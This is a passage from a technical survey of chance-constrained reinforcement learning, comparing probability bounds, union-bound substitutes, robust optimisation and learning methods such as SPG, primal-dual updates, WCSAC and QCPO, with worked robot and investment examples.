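The exponential bound does worse than Cantelli's on policy D but better on the 100-step run. Its advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks. At a tolerance of one in a million, the exponential bound requires a battery of about 55 units for that run, while Cantelli's requires 1,050, far more than the robot could use.

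The earlier example of a robot driving down three streets, fast or slow, shows how much reward this bound can lose. The robot's budget allows one incident, so a violation means at least two, and Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ 2) ≤ E[C]/2. With δ = 0.05, this permits only 0.1 expected incidents. Driving a street fast earns 1 extra and adds 0.2 expected incidents, so the robot can go fast on one street in half its runs. It earns 3.5 on average, compared with 5.73 under the exact constraint. It also never has two incidents, so its probability of violating the budget is zero, although 0.05 is allowed.

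Cantelli's inequality raises the reward to 4.07. The bent line with η = 1 limits the expected number of incidents beyond the first to 0.05, and the robot can then earn 5.69. The robot behaves as in the exact solution, except that it slows down after two incidents because a third would also count toward the limit.

Nemirovski and Shapiro measured the loss from replacing the probability with a bound in an investment problem with 64 risky assets and cash. The investor wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with 95% probability. With the exponential bound, the solution gave a profit of 5.86%, and simulated returns fell short of it in only 0.2% of cases, although the constraint allowed 5%.

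They then recovered part of the loss by tuning the tolerance. They solved the problem with a tolerance above 0.05, simulated the solution to measure its true violation probability, and adjusted the tolerance until that probability was just acceptable. The best setting was 0.3, which gave a promised profit of 6.89% and a simulated shortfall rate of 4.3%. They also calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that no portfolio could have a promised profit above 7.99%.

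Tuning is attractive because it needs only a search over one number. However, the guarantee then depends on simulations instead of the inequality, so it has a certification error. It also takes enough simulations to measure a probability as small as δ.

Assuming that C is normally distributed would allow narrower margins, but Tangri and Calliess show that it can severely underestimate the violation probability. One of their tests used a simulated ant-like robot with a limited battery and a 2% tolerance for exceeding the budget. The trained policies typically kept the average cost about 6.1 standard deviations below the budget. Under a normal distribution, the violation probability would be around one in a billion, but the measured rate was about 0.2%, roughly two million times higher. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 1/(1 + 6.1²) = 2.6%, which is 13 times the measured rate but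 errs on the safe side.

### Adding up the risk of each step

The usual substitute for a joint constraint on staying in a safe set is the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps described earlier, also known as the union bound. It again follows from Markov's inequality, applied to the number N of unsafe steps: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) reports experiments in which policies trained this way were much safer than required.

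With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the expected number of unsafe steps must stay below 0.05, an average failure probability of 0.05% per step. If failures at different steps are independent, the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary, because 100 steps at 0.05% each give a joint probability of 4.9%. It is much stricter than necessary when failures persist, as when the robot gets stuck on the tracks. If every failure lasts 20 steps, the bound allows the robot to fail on only 0.25% of runs, rather than 5%.

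The size of this loss depends on how finely the designer divides time. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that the union bound ignores correlation and becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. A robot that spends two seconds on the tram tracks is unsafe for 20 steps if it makes ten decisions a second, and for 200 if it makes a hundred. Making decisions at the faster rate cuts the permitted failure rate from 0.25% to 0.025%, even though the robot drives the same way.

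For a safe set, the binary record that Schmid and colleagues add to the state avoids this loss by letting the designer count only the first unsafe step.

Discounting can break the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one, where the steps run from 0 to T, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this is the union bound. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, a policy that fails only at the last step, where the discount is largest, could pass the test at δ = 0.05 while failing on 8.6% of runs. Mestres and colleagues restore the guarantee by replacing δ/(T + 1) with

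δγᵀ(1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ⁺¹),

which in this example lowers the limit by about 42%.

The union bound also applies to several requirements at once. Nemirovski and Shapiro give each of m requirements its own tolerance, with the tolerances adding up to at most δ. They would have liked to optimise the tolerances too, but that destroys convexity, so the simplest solution is to set each one to δ/m.

Combining two bounds makes a constraint more conservative than using either bound alone. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits a joint constraint with the union bound and then applies Cantelli's inequality to each part. If ten requirements share a total tolerance of 5% equally, each may be violated with probability 0.5%. Cantelli's inequality then requires a margin of 14.1 standard deviations, although 2.58 would be enough for a normally distributed quantity.

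### A limit on the reward lost

Chen and colleagues bound how much reward the union bound can cost. Let R* be the best reward under the joint chance constraint, and R̂ the best reward when the expected share of unsafe steps must be at most δ/(T + 1). Their Theorem 1 is

R̂ ≤ R* ≤ R̂ + λδT/(T + 1).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the substitute, the rate at which the best reward rises with the permitted share of unsafe steps. The theorem assumes that the agent can represent every policy that depends on the current state. With a sufficiently flexible neural network, the result holds with a small additional error.

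The left inequality holds because every policy that satisfies the substitute also satisfies the chance constraint. To prove the right one, Chen and colleagues raise the substitute's permitted share to δ. Every policy that satisfies the chance constraint also satisfies this relaxed substitute, because at most a share δ of its runs contain any unsafe step, and the share of unsafe steps within a run is at most 1. So R* is at most the best reward under the relaxed substitute. The limit has risen by δ − δ/(T + 1) = δT/(T + 1), and since each further relaxation adds no more reward than the last, the reward rises by at most λ times that amount.

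For long runs the bound is close to λδ, but λ itself depends on the length of the run. It is the reward added per unit of share, and a whole unit is T + 1 unsafe steps. If permitting one more expected unsafe step would add m to the reward, then λ = (T + 1)m and the bound is mδT. For a fixed m, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra but, with probability 5%, leaves the robot on the tracks for 20 of its 100 steps. At δ = 0.05, the chance constraint lets the robot take the shortcut every time. Each attempt adds one expected unsafe step, so the union bound permits it on only 5% of runs. The robot then earns 0.5 extra instead of 10, a loss of 9.5. Here m = 10, and the theorem limits the loss to 10 × 0.05 × 99 = 49.5, about five times the actual loss. The limit is exact if the shortcut always leaves the robot unsafe for all 100 steps. The extra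 reward is then 0.5 under the chance constraint and 0.005 under the union bound, so the loss is 0.495, which equals the theorem's limit.

When δ = 0, the two problems are equivalent. The loss may not be small when δ is small, however, because λ also depends on δ and may rise as the constraint tightens. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. With five obstacles, 20 steps and a flexible policy, the upper bound on the loss shrank as the required safety approached 100%. With one obstacle, 100 steps and a less flexible policy, the bound showed no clear decline. They attribute the difference to the less flexible policy, which had to give up more reward to stay safe.

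### Guarding against every likely disturbance

Robust optimisation avoids probabilities during planning. The designer chooses a set of noise values and requires the policy to stay within budget for every value in the set. If the set contains the actual noise with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy satisfies the chance constraint. The set must exclude some possible values to be useful. In Nemirovski and Shapiro's investment problem, an investor protected against every possible return would hold only cash and make no profit.

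In *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs via Constraint Generation*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2025) use this idea in an algorithm called CGPO. They write the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and an independent noise term, and choose an interval that contains the noise at each step with probability at least p. Over T steps, all the noise terms then fall within their intervals with probability at least pᵀ. They used p = 0.995 in their tests, which gives a lower bound of about 95% for ten steps but only 61% for a hundred.

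CGPO alternates between two optimisations. The first finds the starting state and noise sequence for which the current policy's reward falls furthest below that of the best plan made in hindsight. The second finds the policy that does best against all the bad cases collected so far. If no new case is worse, the policy is optimal within its class for the chosen noise set. CGPO limits this shortfall in reward, but the same alternation could enforce a budget if the first optimisation looked for the noise sequence with the highest total cost.

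In a test with two connected reservoirs, the bad cases CGPO found showed that releasing a constant amount of water would leave both empty in a drought, while releasing water in proportion to the level kept both at safe levels even in the worst case. The policies were short formulas that an operator could read. However, the method may never terminate in general, and Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems need a great deal of computation.

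Intervals for single steps become very conservative over long runs, because the policy must stay within budget even if the worst noise occurs at every step. In the earlier example, each of the 100 steps uses 0.4 or 0.6 units. For 95% over the whole run, each interval must contain its noise with probability 99.95%, so it must include both outcomes. The robust plan then needs a battery of 60 units, the absolute worst case, although 51.6 would be enough. The worst-case margin grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the spread of the total grows only with its square root.

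A single set for the whole noise sequence can exclude such runs of bad luck, but it may still be too large. For normally distributed noise, the obvious choice is an ellipsoid that contains 95% of the probability. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) notes that protecting against every value in this ellipsoid is generally more conservative than using the union bound. Suppose ten independent gusts must each stay below their own limit. The ellipsoid requires a margin of 4.28 standard deviations for each gust and the union bound requires 2.58, while the exact answer is 2.57.

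Nemirovski shows that, under mild conditions, every convex substitute for a linear chance constraint is equivalent to protecting against all the noise in some convex set. That set can contain less than 95% of the noise, or even none of it. For independent noise terms between −1 and 1 with mean zero, a simplified form of the exponential bound corresponds to a ball of radius √(2 ln(1/δ)), or 2.45 at δ = 0.05. In the 100-step example, the noise is a list of 100 values, each 1 or −1, so every possible list lies at a distance of 10 from the centre, well outside the ball. Protecting against the ball still guarantees the 5% limit with a battery of 52.4 units, because the guarantee concerns only the sum of the noise, in which most of the positive and negative values cancel.

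## Reinforcement learning on the violation probability itself

Replacing the violation probability with an easier bound can leave most of the tolerance unused. In reinforcement learning, an agent can avoid this by estimating the violation probability q from sampled runs and adjusting its policy to lower q, without knowing the transition probabilities. The main difficulty is noise, because an acceptable policy rarely fails and a batch of runs therefore contains few failures to learn from.

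### The gradient of the violation probability

Policy gradient methods represent a policy by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent completes some runs, estimates how its average reward would change if each number in θ rose slightly, and moves θ a small step in the direction that increases the reward. These rates of change form the gradient, written ∇. The estimate uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken in a run. Moving θ in the direction of a run's score makes those actions more likely. The classic algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies each run's score by its total reward, so actions from high-reward runs become more likely relative to the rest.

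The same method works for q:

∇q(θ) = E[ 1{C > d} · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here 1{C > d} is the violation indicator, which equals 1 if the run exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise. The derivation starts by writing q as the sum of each trajectory's probability times its indicator. Only the probability depends on θ, and its gradient equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This logarithm has terms for the environment's transitions, which don't depend on θ, and terms for the agent's actions, whose gradients give the score. The formula never differentiates the indicator, so it holds even though the indicator jumps at the budget.

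In the three-street example, going fast causes an incident with probability 0.2, and two incidents exceed the budget. Suppose the robot goes fast on each street with probability p = 0.5, so θ is the single number p. Each fast street adds 1/p = 2 to the score, and each slow one subtracts 1/(1 − p) = 2. A run that exceeds the budget has at least two fast streets, so its score is 2 or 6. The indicator times the score averages 0.108, which is also the derivative of the exact formula for q. Lowering p by 0.01 therefore reduces q from 2.8% to about 2.7%.

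An algorithm that Chow and colleagues published in 2018 multiplies the score by the violation indicator. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derived an explicit gradient for the joint constraint. They believed it was the first for probabilistic constraints, but Chow and colleagues seem to have priority because the joint constraint is a special case of a limit on total cost.

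### Multiplying the score by safety

Chen and colleagues call their first estimate SPG-REINFORCE, where SPG stands for "safe policy gradient". It multiplies the score by 1 if the whole run is safe and by 0 otherwise, and the agent moves θ to increase the probability of safety. A failed run contributes nothing to this estimate, even if the agent acted well until the last step. Early in training, many runs may fail, and these affect the policy only through their reward.

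Their second estimate, SPG-Actor-Critic, gives each step its own multiplier. It multiplies the score at step t by the probability that the run will stay safe from step t + 1 to the end, as predicted by a second learned function called the critic. If the run has already become unsafe, the multiplier is 0. If a run first becomes unsafe at step 15, its earlier steps still contribute to the estimate.

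The critic also reduces noise by replacing the outcome of the rest of the run, which is partly luck, with its probability. If the critic is accurate, this can't increase the variance of any single step's contribution. But the contributions may partly cancel, so the argument doesn't extend to their sum. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the multipliers has lower variance, but their theorem leaves out the scores, and they describe the claim that the full gradient has lower variance as an intuition.

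In the street example, the exact variance of an estimate from one run is easy to calculate:

| Multiplier of the score | Variance at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 if the run stays within budget (SPG-REINFORCE) | 11.5 |
| Probability of staying within budget, from a perfect critic (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 11.2 |
| 1 if the run exceeds the budget | 0.52 |
| Perfect critic's probability minus its average over the available actions | 0.013 |

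A perfect critic barely helps on its own, because most of the noise comes from safe runs. Action probabilities always add up to 1, so scores average to zero over all runs. The scores of the many safe runs therefore almost cancel, but the cancellation doesn't happen within a single run. Multiplying the scores by the violation indicator removes the safe runs and gives the same average gradient with the opposite sign. Combining the critic with a standard baseline, which subtracts the average safety of the available actions, works even better. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the score at each step averages to zero given the state.

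For the same reason, the critic's prediction must depend on the action. If it depended only on the state, the average gradient would be zero. In one test, Chen and colleagues used a two-parameter critic that predicted safety from the distance to the nearest obstacle. Such a critic works only if it uses the distance after the agent's move.

That test used the navigation task with five obstacles described earlier and required 95% safety. Over 250,000 training runs, average safety approached 95% under both estimates, but it did so faster and with less variation under SPG-Actor-Critic. Average rewards were similar.

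Chen and colleagues also ran a harder test on a simulated lunar lander, whose speed had to stay below 0.9 throughout the landing, again with 95% probability. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 landings. Without a constraint, 84.3% of landings were safe. An expected-cost constraint raised this to 89.0%, SPG-REINFORCE to 93.3% and SPG-Actor-Critic to 95.3%. SPG-Actor-Critic also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained method. With 2,000 landings per method, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so we can't confirm that average safety is above 95% even for SPG-Actor-Critic. It is also hard to tell from the average whether each of the ten policies was acceptable.

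They also tested SPG-Actor-Critic on two navigation tasks from Safety Gym:

| Training method | PointGoal1: reward | PointGoal1: safety | CarGoal1: reward | CarGoal1: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.6% | 17.65 | 79.9% |
| Expected-cost constraint | 5.63 | 89.4% | 7.85 | 89.4% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 | 94.3% | 14.62 | 99.1% |

SPG-Actor-Critic beat the expected-cost method on both reward and safety, although on PointGoal1 the difference in reward was small compared with the variation between runs. The results cover ten policies per method, each evaluated five times. The safety figures may be shares of safe steps rather than of fully safe runs, because if each evaluation was a single run, the share of fully safe runs would have to be a multiple of 2%.

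### Adjusting the price of a violation

To solve the constrained problem, the agent learns the policy and the Lagrange multiplier λ together. It alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + α(∇(average reward) − λ∇q)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(q̂ − δ)).

Here q̂ is the share of the latest runs that violate the budget, and α and η are step sizes. The first update improves the policy under a penalty of λ per violation, and the second raises λ if violations are too frequent. This is the primal-dual method, with θ as the primal variable and λ as the dual variable. Chen and colleagues use a single run for each update. At δ = 0.05, a violation then raises λ by 0.95η and a safe run lowers it by 0.05η, so λ holds steady on average when 1 run in 20 violates the budget.

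This rule limits the share of failures during training. Over K updates, λ rises by at least η times the number of failures minus ηδK, so

share of failed runs ≤ δ + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηK).

If λ stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as training continues. In the navigation test, η was 0.002 and λ started at 0. The average λ settled at about 20 for SPG-REINFORCE. If the final value was similar, the bound after 250,000 runs is 0.05 + 20/500 = 0.09, or 9%.

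Chen and colleagues prove two results about the long-run average over all the policies produced in training. The average probability of safety is at least 1 − δ, and the average reward is at least P* − η(1 − δ)²/2 − ε, where P* is the best reward a single policy can earn under the constraint. With step size η = 0.002 and δ = 0.05, the middle term is only 0.0009. The results also require every policy update to come within ε of the best possible policy for the current λ. Gradient steps on a neural network can't guarantee this, and in the experiments Chen and colleagues took only one step before changing λ. Their proof that λ stays bounded also assumes that some policy keeps the violation probability strictly below δ.

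Even when these assumptions hold, the final policy may not be safe. In the street example, the best policy changes at λ = 5 from "always fast", with a violation probability of 10.4%, to a safer policy with 4%. Suppose the robot solves the problem exactly after every change in λ. Then λ stays near 5, and the robot uses "always fast" in about 15.6% of iterations, which brings the average violation probability to 5%. If training stops on one of those iterations, the final policy has about twice the allowed violation probability.

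The guarantee does cover a mixture that stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the mixture may violate the constraint badly. The second problem is worse if a company draws a policy once for each robot instead of once for each run, because some robots would then permanently use a policy whose violation probability exceeds the tolerance.

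### Steadying the multiplier

In practice, λ and the policy often oscillate because λ depends on the accumulated history of violations. λ keeps rising until q falls below δ, and by then it may be too high. The policy then stays too cautious until λ has fallen enough, after which violations become more frequent again.

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a feedback control problem, where λ is the control input and the probability of safety is the output. The usual update is integral control, because λ depends on the running total of past errors. The alternative is proportional control, also known as the penalty method, which sets λ to a fixed weight times the current excess q̂ − δ. It reacts immediately, but λ is positive only while the constraint is violated. If λ must be 5 to hold q at δ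 and the weight is 100, q settles about 5 percentage points above δ. A weight of 1,000 reduces the excess, but an error of one percentage point in q̂ then changes λ by 10.

Peng and colleagues combine the two:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I).

Δ is the current excess, I is its running total (never below 0), and K_P and K_I are fixed weights. The proportional term reacts quickly, and the integral term removes the lasting violation.

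A strict tolerance also makes I slow to recover from early failures. With δ = 0.001, a policy that fails half the time adds 0.499 to I at every update, while a perfectly safe policy subtracts only 0.001. Ten such failing updates at the start would take about 5,000 violation-free updates to undo, and the policy would be overcautious throughout. Peng and colleagues therefore leave I unchanged when the excess is above 0.2, and add only 30% of the excess when it is between 0.05 and 0.2. The "separated" in the method's name refers to this rule.

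Their method also calculates the gradient of q differently. It replaces the indicator with a steep but smooth curve and differentiates through a model of the environment, which must be differentiable. The steeper the curve, the fewer runs are close enough to the limit to affect the estimate.

They tested the method on a simulated car that earned reward for following another car closely but had to keep a minimum gap for 40 steps, with a required probability of 90% in one version and 99.9% in the other. A penalty weight of 12 was too small to meet the requirement, while a weight of 80 caused rapid oscillation, especially at 90%. Integral control alone met the requirement without a lasting error but oscillated at 90%. The combined method met both requirements and earned the highest reward of the methods that did. In a separate test at 99.9%, with initial policies that failed more than half the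 time, removing the separation rule made the integral term I jump at the start and kept the reward low for a long time.

These results come from learning curves averaged over five training runs on a single task. They suggest that the method makes training steadier, but Peng and colleagues do not prove that the final policy meets the constraint.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Other researchers have proved that the last policy converges, mostly for limits on expected cost. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a 2020 method called NPG-PD guaranteed convergence only for the average over iterations, and methods from 2024 extended the guarantee to the last policy for problems with a single constraint.

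*Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) allows several constraints and continuous actions. It stabilises λ by subtracting (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian, the combined objective in which λ weights the constraint violation. For a given policy, the best λ is then the excess cost divided by ω. The problem is therefore equivalent to the penalty method with a weight of 1/ω, so it also leaves a lasting violation. If λ settles at 5, ω must be at most 0.002 to keep the excess to at most 0.01. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit in advance, though choosing how much requires a rough idea of where λ will settle.

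If ω shrinks in proportion to the permitted error, halving the error multiplies the number of samples in their bound by roughly 16 to 64, depending on the policy class. Lu and colleagues instead bound the number of policy gradient evaluations. Their main algorithm regularises λ and adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the best policy for each λ unique. Halving the error multiplies their bound by about 11. Unlike many earlier results, theirs doesn't require every state to be a possible starting state. In a test with only two actions, NPG-PD kept oscillating, while one of their methods converged to the best reward without violating the constraint.

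Montenegro and colleagues include the violation indicator among the costs their software can handle, but warn that their guarantee does not generally extend to such constraints. Adding the remaining budget to the state can get around this by turning q into an ordinary expected cost. A guarantee for expected costs could then apply, if its other assumptions hold for the enlarged problem and the policy can use the remaining budget. Even then, the guarantee is only that q will get close to δ after enough training, so a designer still has to test the final policy on fresh runs, as Lu and Yi do before accepting a policy.

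### Two earlier algorithms

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, were among the first to train an agent with a limit on the probability of failure. Their error states end a run, as an explosion in a chemical plant would, and they argued that it is inappropriate to count the cost of an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake. They kept the probability of reaching an error state separate from the reward and wrote it as the expected value of a cost that is 1 if the run reaches an error state and 0 otherwise.

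Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises ξ times the reward minus the probability of failure, and raises the weight ξ until that probability exceeds the limit. This is equivalent to starting with a very large λ and lowering it. The early policies are therefore cautious, which is an advantage over starting at λ = 0, as Chen and colleagues did. Geibel and Wysotzki used the algorithm to control a tank that has random inflows and feeds a distillation column. Earlier chance-constrained solutions to this problem assumed linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, but the learning algorithm needed neither assumption. However, the method is a heuristic, it considers only deterministic policies, and it may not converge when states are continuous.

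Chow and colleagues later proved convergence for limits on a total cost. Their step sizes shrink over time, and λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ. Under these conditions, the policies converge to a local optimum, which no small change can improve but may be far from the best policy. They also developed an actor-critic version that adds the remaining budget to the state and applies a penalty of λ at the end of a run that exceeds the budget.

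They tested the algorithms on a buyer who has 20 periods to make a purchase. Each period, the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves, and waiting costs 0.1. The discounted total cost could reach 3 in at most 5% of runs. The results for three of the actor-critic algorithms were:

| Constraint | Average cost | VaR (5% tail) | CVaR (5% tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
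| Chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| CVaR at most 3 | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |

The chance-constrained policy met its limit but had a worse tail than the unconstrained policy. Its average cost was also 37% higher than that of the policy trained under the CVaR constraint. The CVaR policy satisfies the chance constraint too, so the chance-constrained algorithm did not find the best policy. Chow and colleagues tested only the CVaR algorithms on online advertising.

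Later methods have made training steadier and given more precise convergence rates, at least for expected costs. They have also made it practical to train larger neural networks under a constraint on the violation probability. Training can still settle in a poor local optimum, because the gradient gives only local information.

### When failures are rare

Suppose the agent estimates q from N independent runs. The estimate has variance q(1 − q)/N, so its variance relative to q² is

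(1 − q)/(qN).

At q = 0.02 and N = 100, the standard error is 70% of q. A batch contains two failures on average, and 13% of batches contain none. Reducing the standard error to 10% of q takes 4,900 runs at q = 0.02 and about 100,000 at q = 0.001. Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 runs for each update, which gives a standard error of about 49% of q at their stricter tolerance of 0.001. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 runs in the purchasing test, which is feasible in a simple simulation but rarely on a physical robot.

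The gradient is harder to estimate than q itself. The lunar lander's network has about 125,000 weights, and in a batch with two failures, the violation indicator gives only two scores for working out how to change them all. The problem gets worse as training makes the policy safer, because there are fewer failures to learn from. A critic can help by spreading information from past failures to similar states, but it has to learn from the same rare events.

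A designer with a simulator can make failures occur more often. Suppose storms occur on 10% of days and cause all the failures, so that a robot with q = 0.02 fails on 20% of stormy days. The designer can simulate 100 stormy days and multiply the failure rate by 0.1. The standard error is then 20% of q, compared with 70% for 100 ordinary days. This is a simple case of importance sampling, which Chow and colleagues suggested as future work. The designer must know which conditions cause failures and how common they are. An agent can also learn more from each run by recording the total cost, instead of only whether it exceeded the budget, and using these totals to estimate the quantiles or moments of the total cost.

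## Learning the quantiles and moments of the cost

If the budget is 10, an agent that only counts violations treats a run with a total cost of 9.9 the same as one with a total cost of 2. Several methods instead use the total cost C of every run to learn the distribution of C, or a feature of it such as a quantile or the variance, and then constrain the learned distribution or feature.

### Distributional critics

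An ordinary critic predicts the average cost still to come. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that cost, using the fact that

C(s, a) has the same distribution as c(s, a) + γC(s′, a′).

C(s, a) is the total cost from state s onwards if the agent takes action a, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The recursion for the violation probability q(s, b, h) relies on the same fact. If the policy ignores the remaining budget b, an undiscounted critic gives, for every b at once, the probability that the remaining cost exceeds b. If the policy uses b, the critic must also take b as an input.

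Many of these critics represent the distribution by its quantiles and learn them by quantile regression. Suppose z is the current estimate of the 95% quantile. For each sampled cost, the loss is 0.95 per unit of difference if z is below the cost and 0.05 per unit if z is above it. The average loss is lowest when 0.95 × P(C > z) equals 0.05 × P(C < z), which happens when 5% of the costs lie above z. That z is the value-at-risk (VaR) at δ = 0.05.

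Rare events are still a problem, as they are for other critics, but a critic can combine parts of different runs. If some runs show that a street often leads to a certain junction, and others show that the junction is occasionally very costly, the critic's estimate for the street can reflect that risk. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two methods with distributional critics violated constraints less often than methods that limit the average cost. It also warns that estimating conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) directly from sampled runs can become less accurate when states have many dimensions.

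### Assuming a normal distribution

A simpler critic learns only the mean and variance and assumes that the cost is normally distributed. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) adds such a critic to soft actor-critic, which needs fewer samples because it reuses old experience. The variance has its own recursion. If the cost of the current step is known, the variance of the cost to come is γ² times the sum of the average variance from the next step onwards and the variance of the next step's predicted means.

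For a normal distribution, CVaR has a simple formula, and the constraint becomes

μ + σ·φ(Φ⁻¹(δ))/δ ≤ d,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost, and φ is the standard normal density. At δ = 0.05 the multiplier of σ is 2.06, less than half the 4.36 that Cantelli's inequality requires without assuming any particular distribution. WCSAC applies this limit to the cost still to come from each state it trains on, so the limit takes no account of what the agent has already spent.

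The idea came from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which needed a formula quick enough to evaluate for every data point at every update. The paper acknowledges that a normal distribution has a light tail but accepts this because a collision limits the loss. That limit is not enough for a chance constraint. Suppose a policy costs 12 on 10% of runs and nothing on the rest, with a budget of 10. Its mean is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 3.6, so the formula gives a CVaR of 8.6 at δ = 0.05. The policy passes, although its true CVaR is 12 and it exceeds the budget twice as often as δ allows. Cantelli's inequality shows that a policy can pass this test with a violation probability as high as 19%.

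Yang, Simão and colleagues, who developed WCSAC, later acknowledged in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022) that its normal approximation may underestimate the cost. They added a version with quantile regression, which behaves more cautiously and does better when costs are not normally distributed.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) continues this approach by combining a quantile critic with a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the CVaR of recent runs. The method had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, but a low cost does not establish that the violation probability is within a stated tolerance.

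### The gradient of a quantile

A constraint on CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint even when the critic is perfect. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by constraining the VaR itself. Its algorithm, Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), maximises the average reward minus λ(VaR_δ(C) − d).

The usual per-step policy gradient works only for a quantity that is an expected sum of per-step terms, and a quantile isn't one. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between two streets that each cost 1 unit. The remaining cost is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 5 after the first street and 8 after the second. The 95% quantile of the total cost is 10.3, but averaging the 95% quantiles of the two remaining costs and adding 1 gives only 9.1. This figure is too low because nearly all the costliest runs use the second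 street.

Jung and colleagues correct for this with a weighted average. They weight each next state in proportion to the probability density of the total cost at the quantile, given that state. In the example, almost all the weight falls on the second street, and the estimate is 10.6, which is still not exact but has a much smaller error. Their first theorem bounds the error when the distribution is smooth enough near the quantile.

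They then turn the weights into an extra cost for each step:

extra cost = (w − 1)·(c + γv(s′)),

where w is the weight, scaled to average 1, and v(s′) is the quantile of the remaining cost from the next state. Steps that tend to lead to the quantile become more expensive, and others become cheaper. The expected sum of the ordinary and extra costs approximates the quantile, so the usual policy gradient applies. The extra cost depends on the policy, so QCPO calculates it for the old policy and keeps it fixed during the update. This adds an error that grows with the difference between the old and new policies.

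The proof of this step assumes that the state and action completely determine the next state, so all the randomness in a run's cost comes from the agent's random choices. The theory therefore doesn't cover a robot that faces unpredictable wind, the kind of randomness that chance constraints usually address.

QCPO also needs the probability density in the tail, where the critic has few quantiles to go on. Jung and colleagues turn to large-deviation theory, which describes how quickly extreme outcomes become improbable. For example, the probability that the average of many independent costs stays well above its mean falls exponentially with the number of costs. A "rate function" gives the speed of this fall for each distance from the mean. The true rate function is hard to derive for an MDP, so QCPO assumes a Weibull tail:

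P(C > x) = exp(−(x/β)^α).

It learns α and β for each state from the highest few quantiles. With α = 2 the tail falls off about as fast as a normal distribution's, and with a smaller α it falls off more slowly. Large-deviation theory makes an exponential form plausible, but using a power of x is an assumption.

The experiments used three simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a series of goals without touching other objects. Each step in contact with a wrong object cost 1, and the budget was 15 over 1,000 steps. Jung and colleagues set tolerances of 10% and 20% and trained each method ten times with different random seeds. A method that kept the average cost near 15 exceeded the budget on about 35% of runs. WCSAC met the tolerances only on the simplest task. QCPO kept the violation probability close to the target on all three, and on the simplest task it earned more reward than WCSAC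 because it used more of the permitted risk.

A method that aims exactly at the tolerance has no safety margin, so estimation errors will make some of its policies exceed that tolerance. The tolerances were also fairly loose, so violations were common enough to learn from.

### From a limit on the run to limits in each state

In these methods, the policy doesn't necessarily observe the cost so far. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy this cost as a rank between 0 and 1. A rank of 0.9 means the cost so far is higher than on 90% of the occasions when the policy reaches the current state.

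They show the benefit on a small ten-step problem with a cost limit of 15. When the limit applied to the average cost, the best reward was 15.00 with or without the rank. When it applied to the average cost of the worst half of runs, the rank raised the best reward from 12.07 to 14.40, and for the worst tenth, from 9.40 to 13.93. Knowing the past cost helps more when the constraint concerns the tail, as the three-streets example also suggested.

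To calculate the rank, their algorithm, Risk-Aware Constrained RL (RAC), trains a second critic to learn the distribution of the cost already accumulated on the way to each state. The critic uses functions that are easy to invert, so the agent can enter its actual cost and get the rank.

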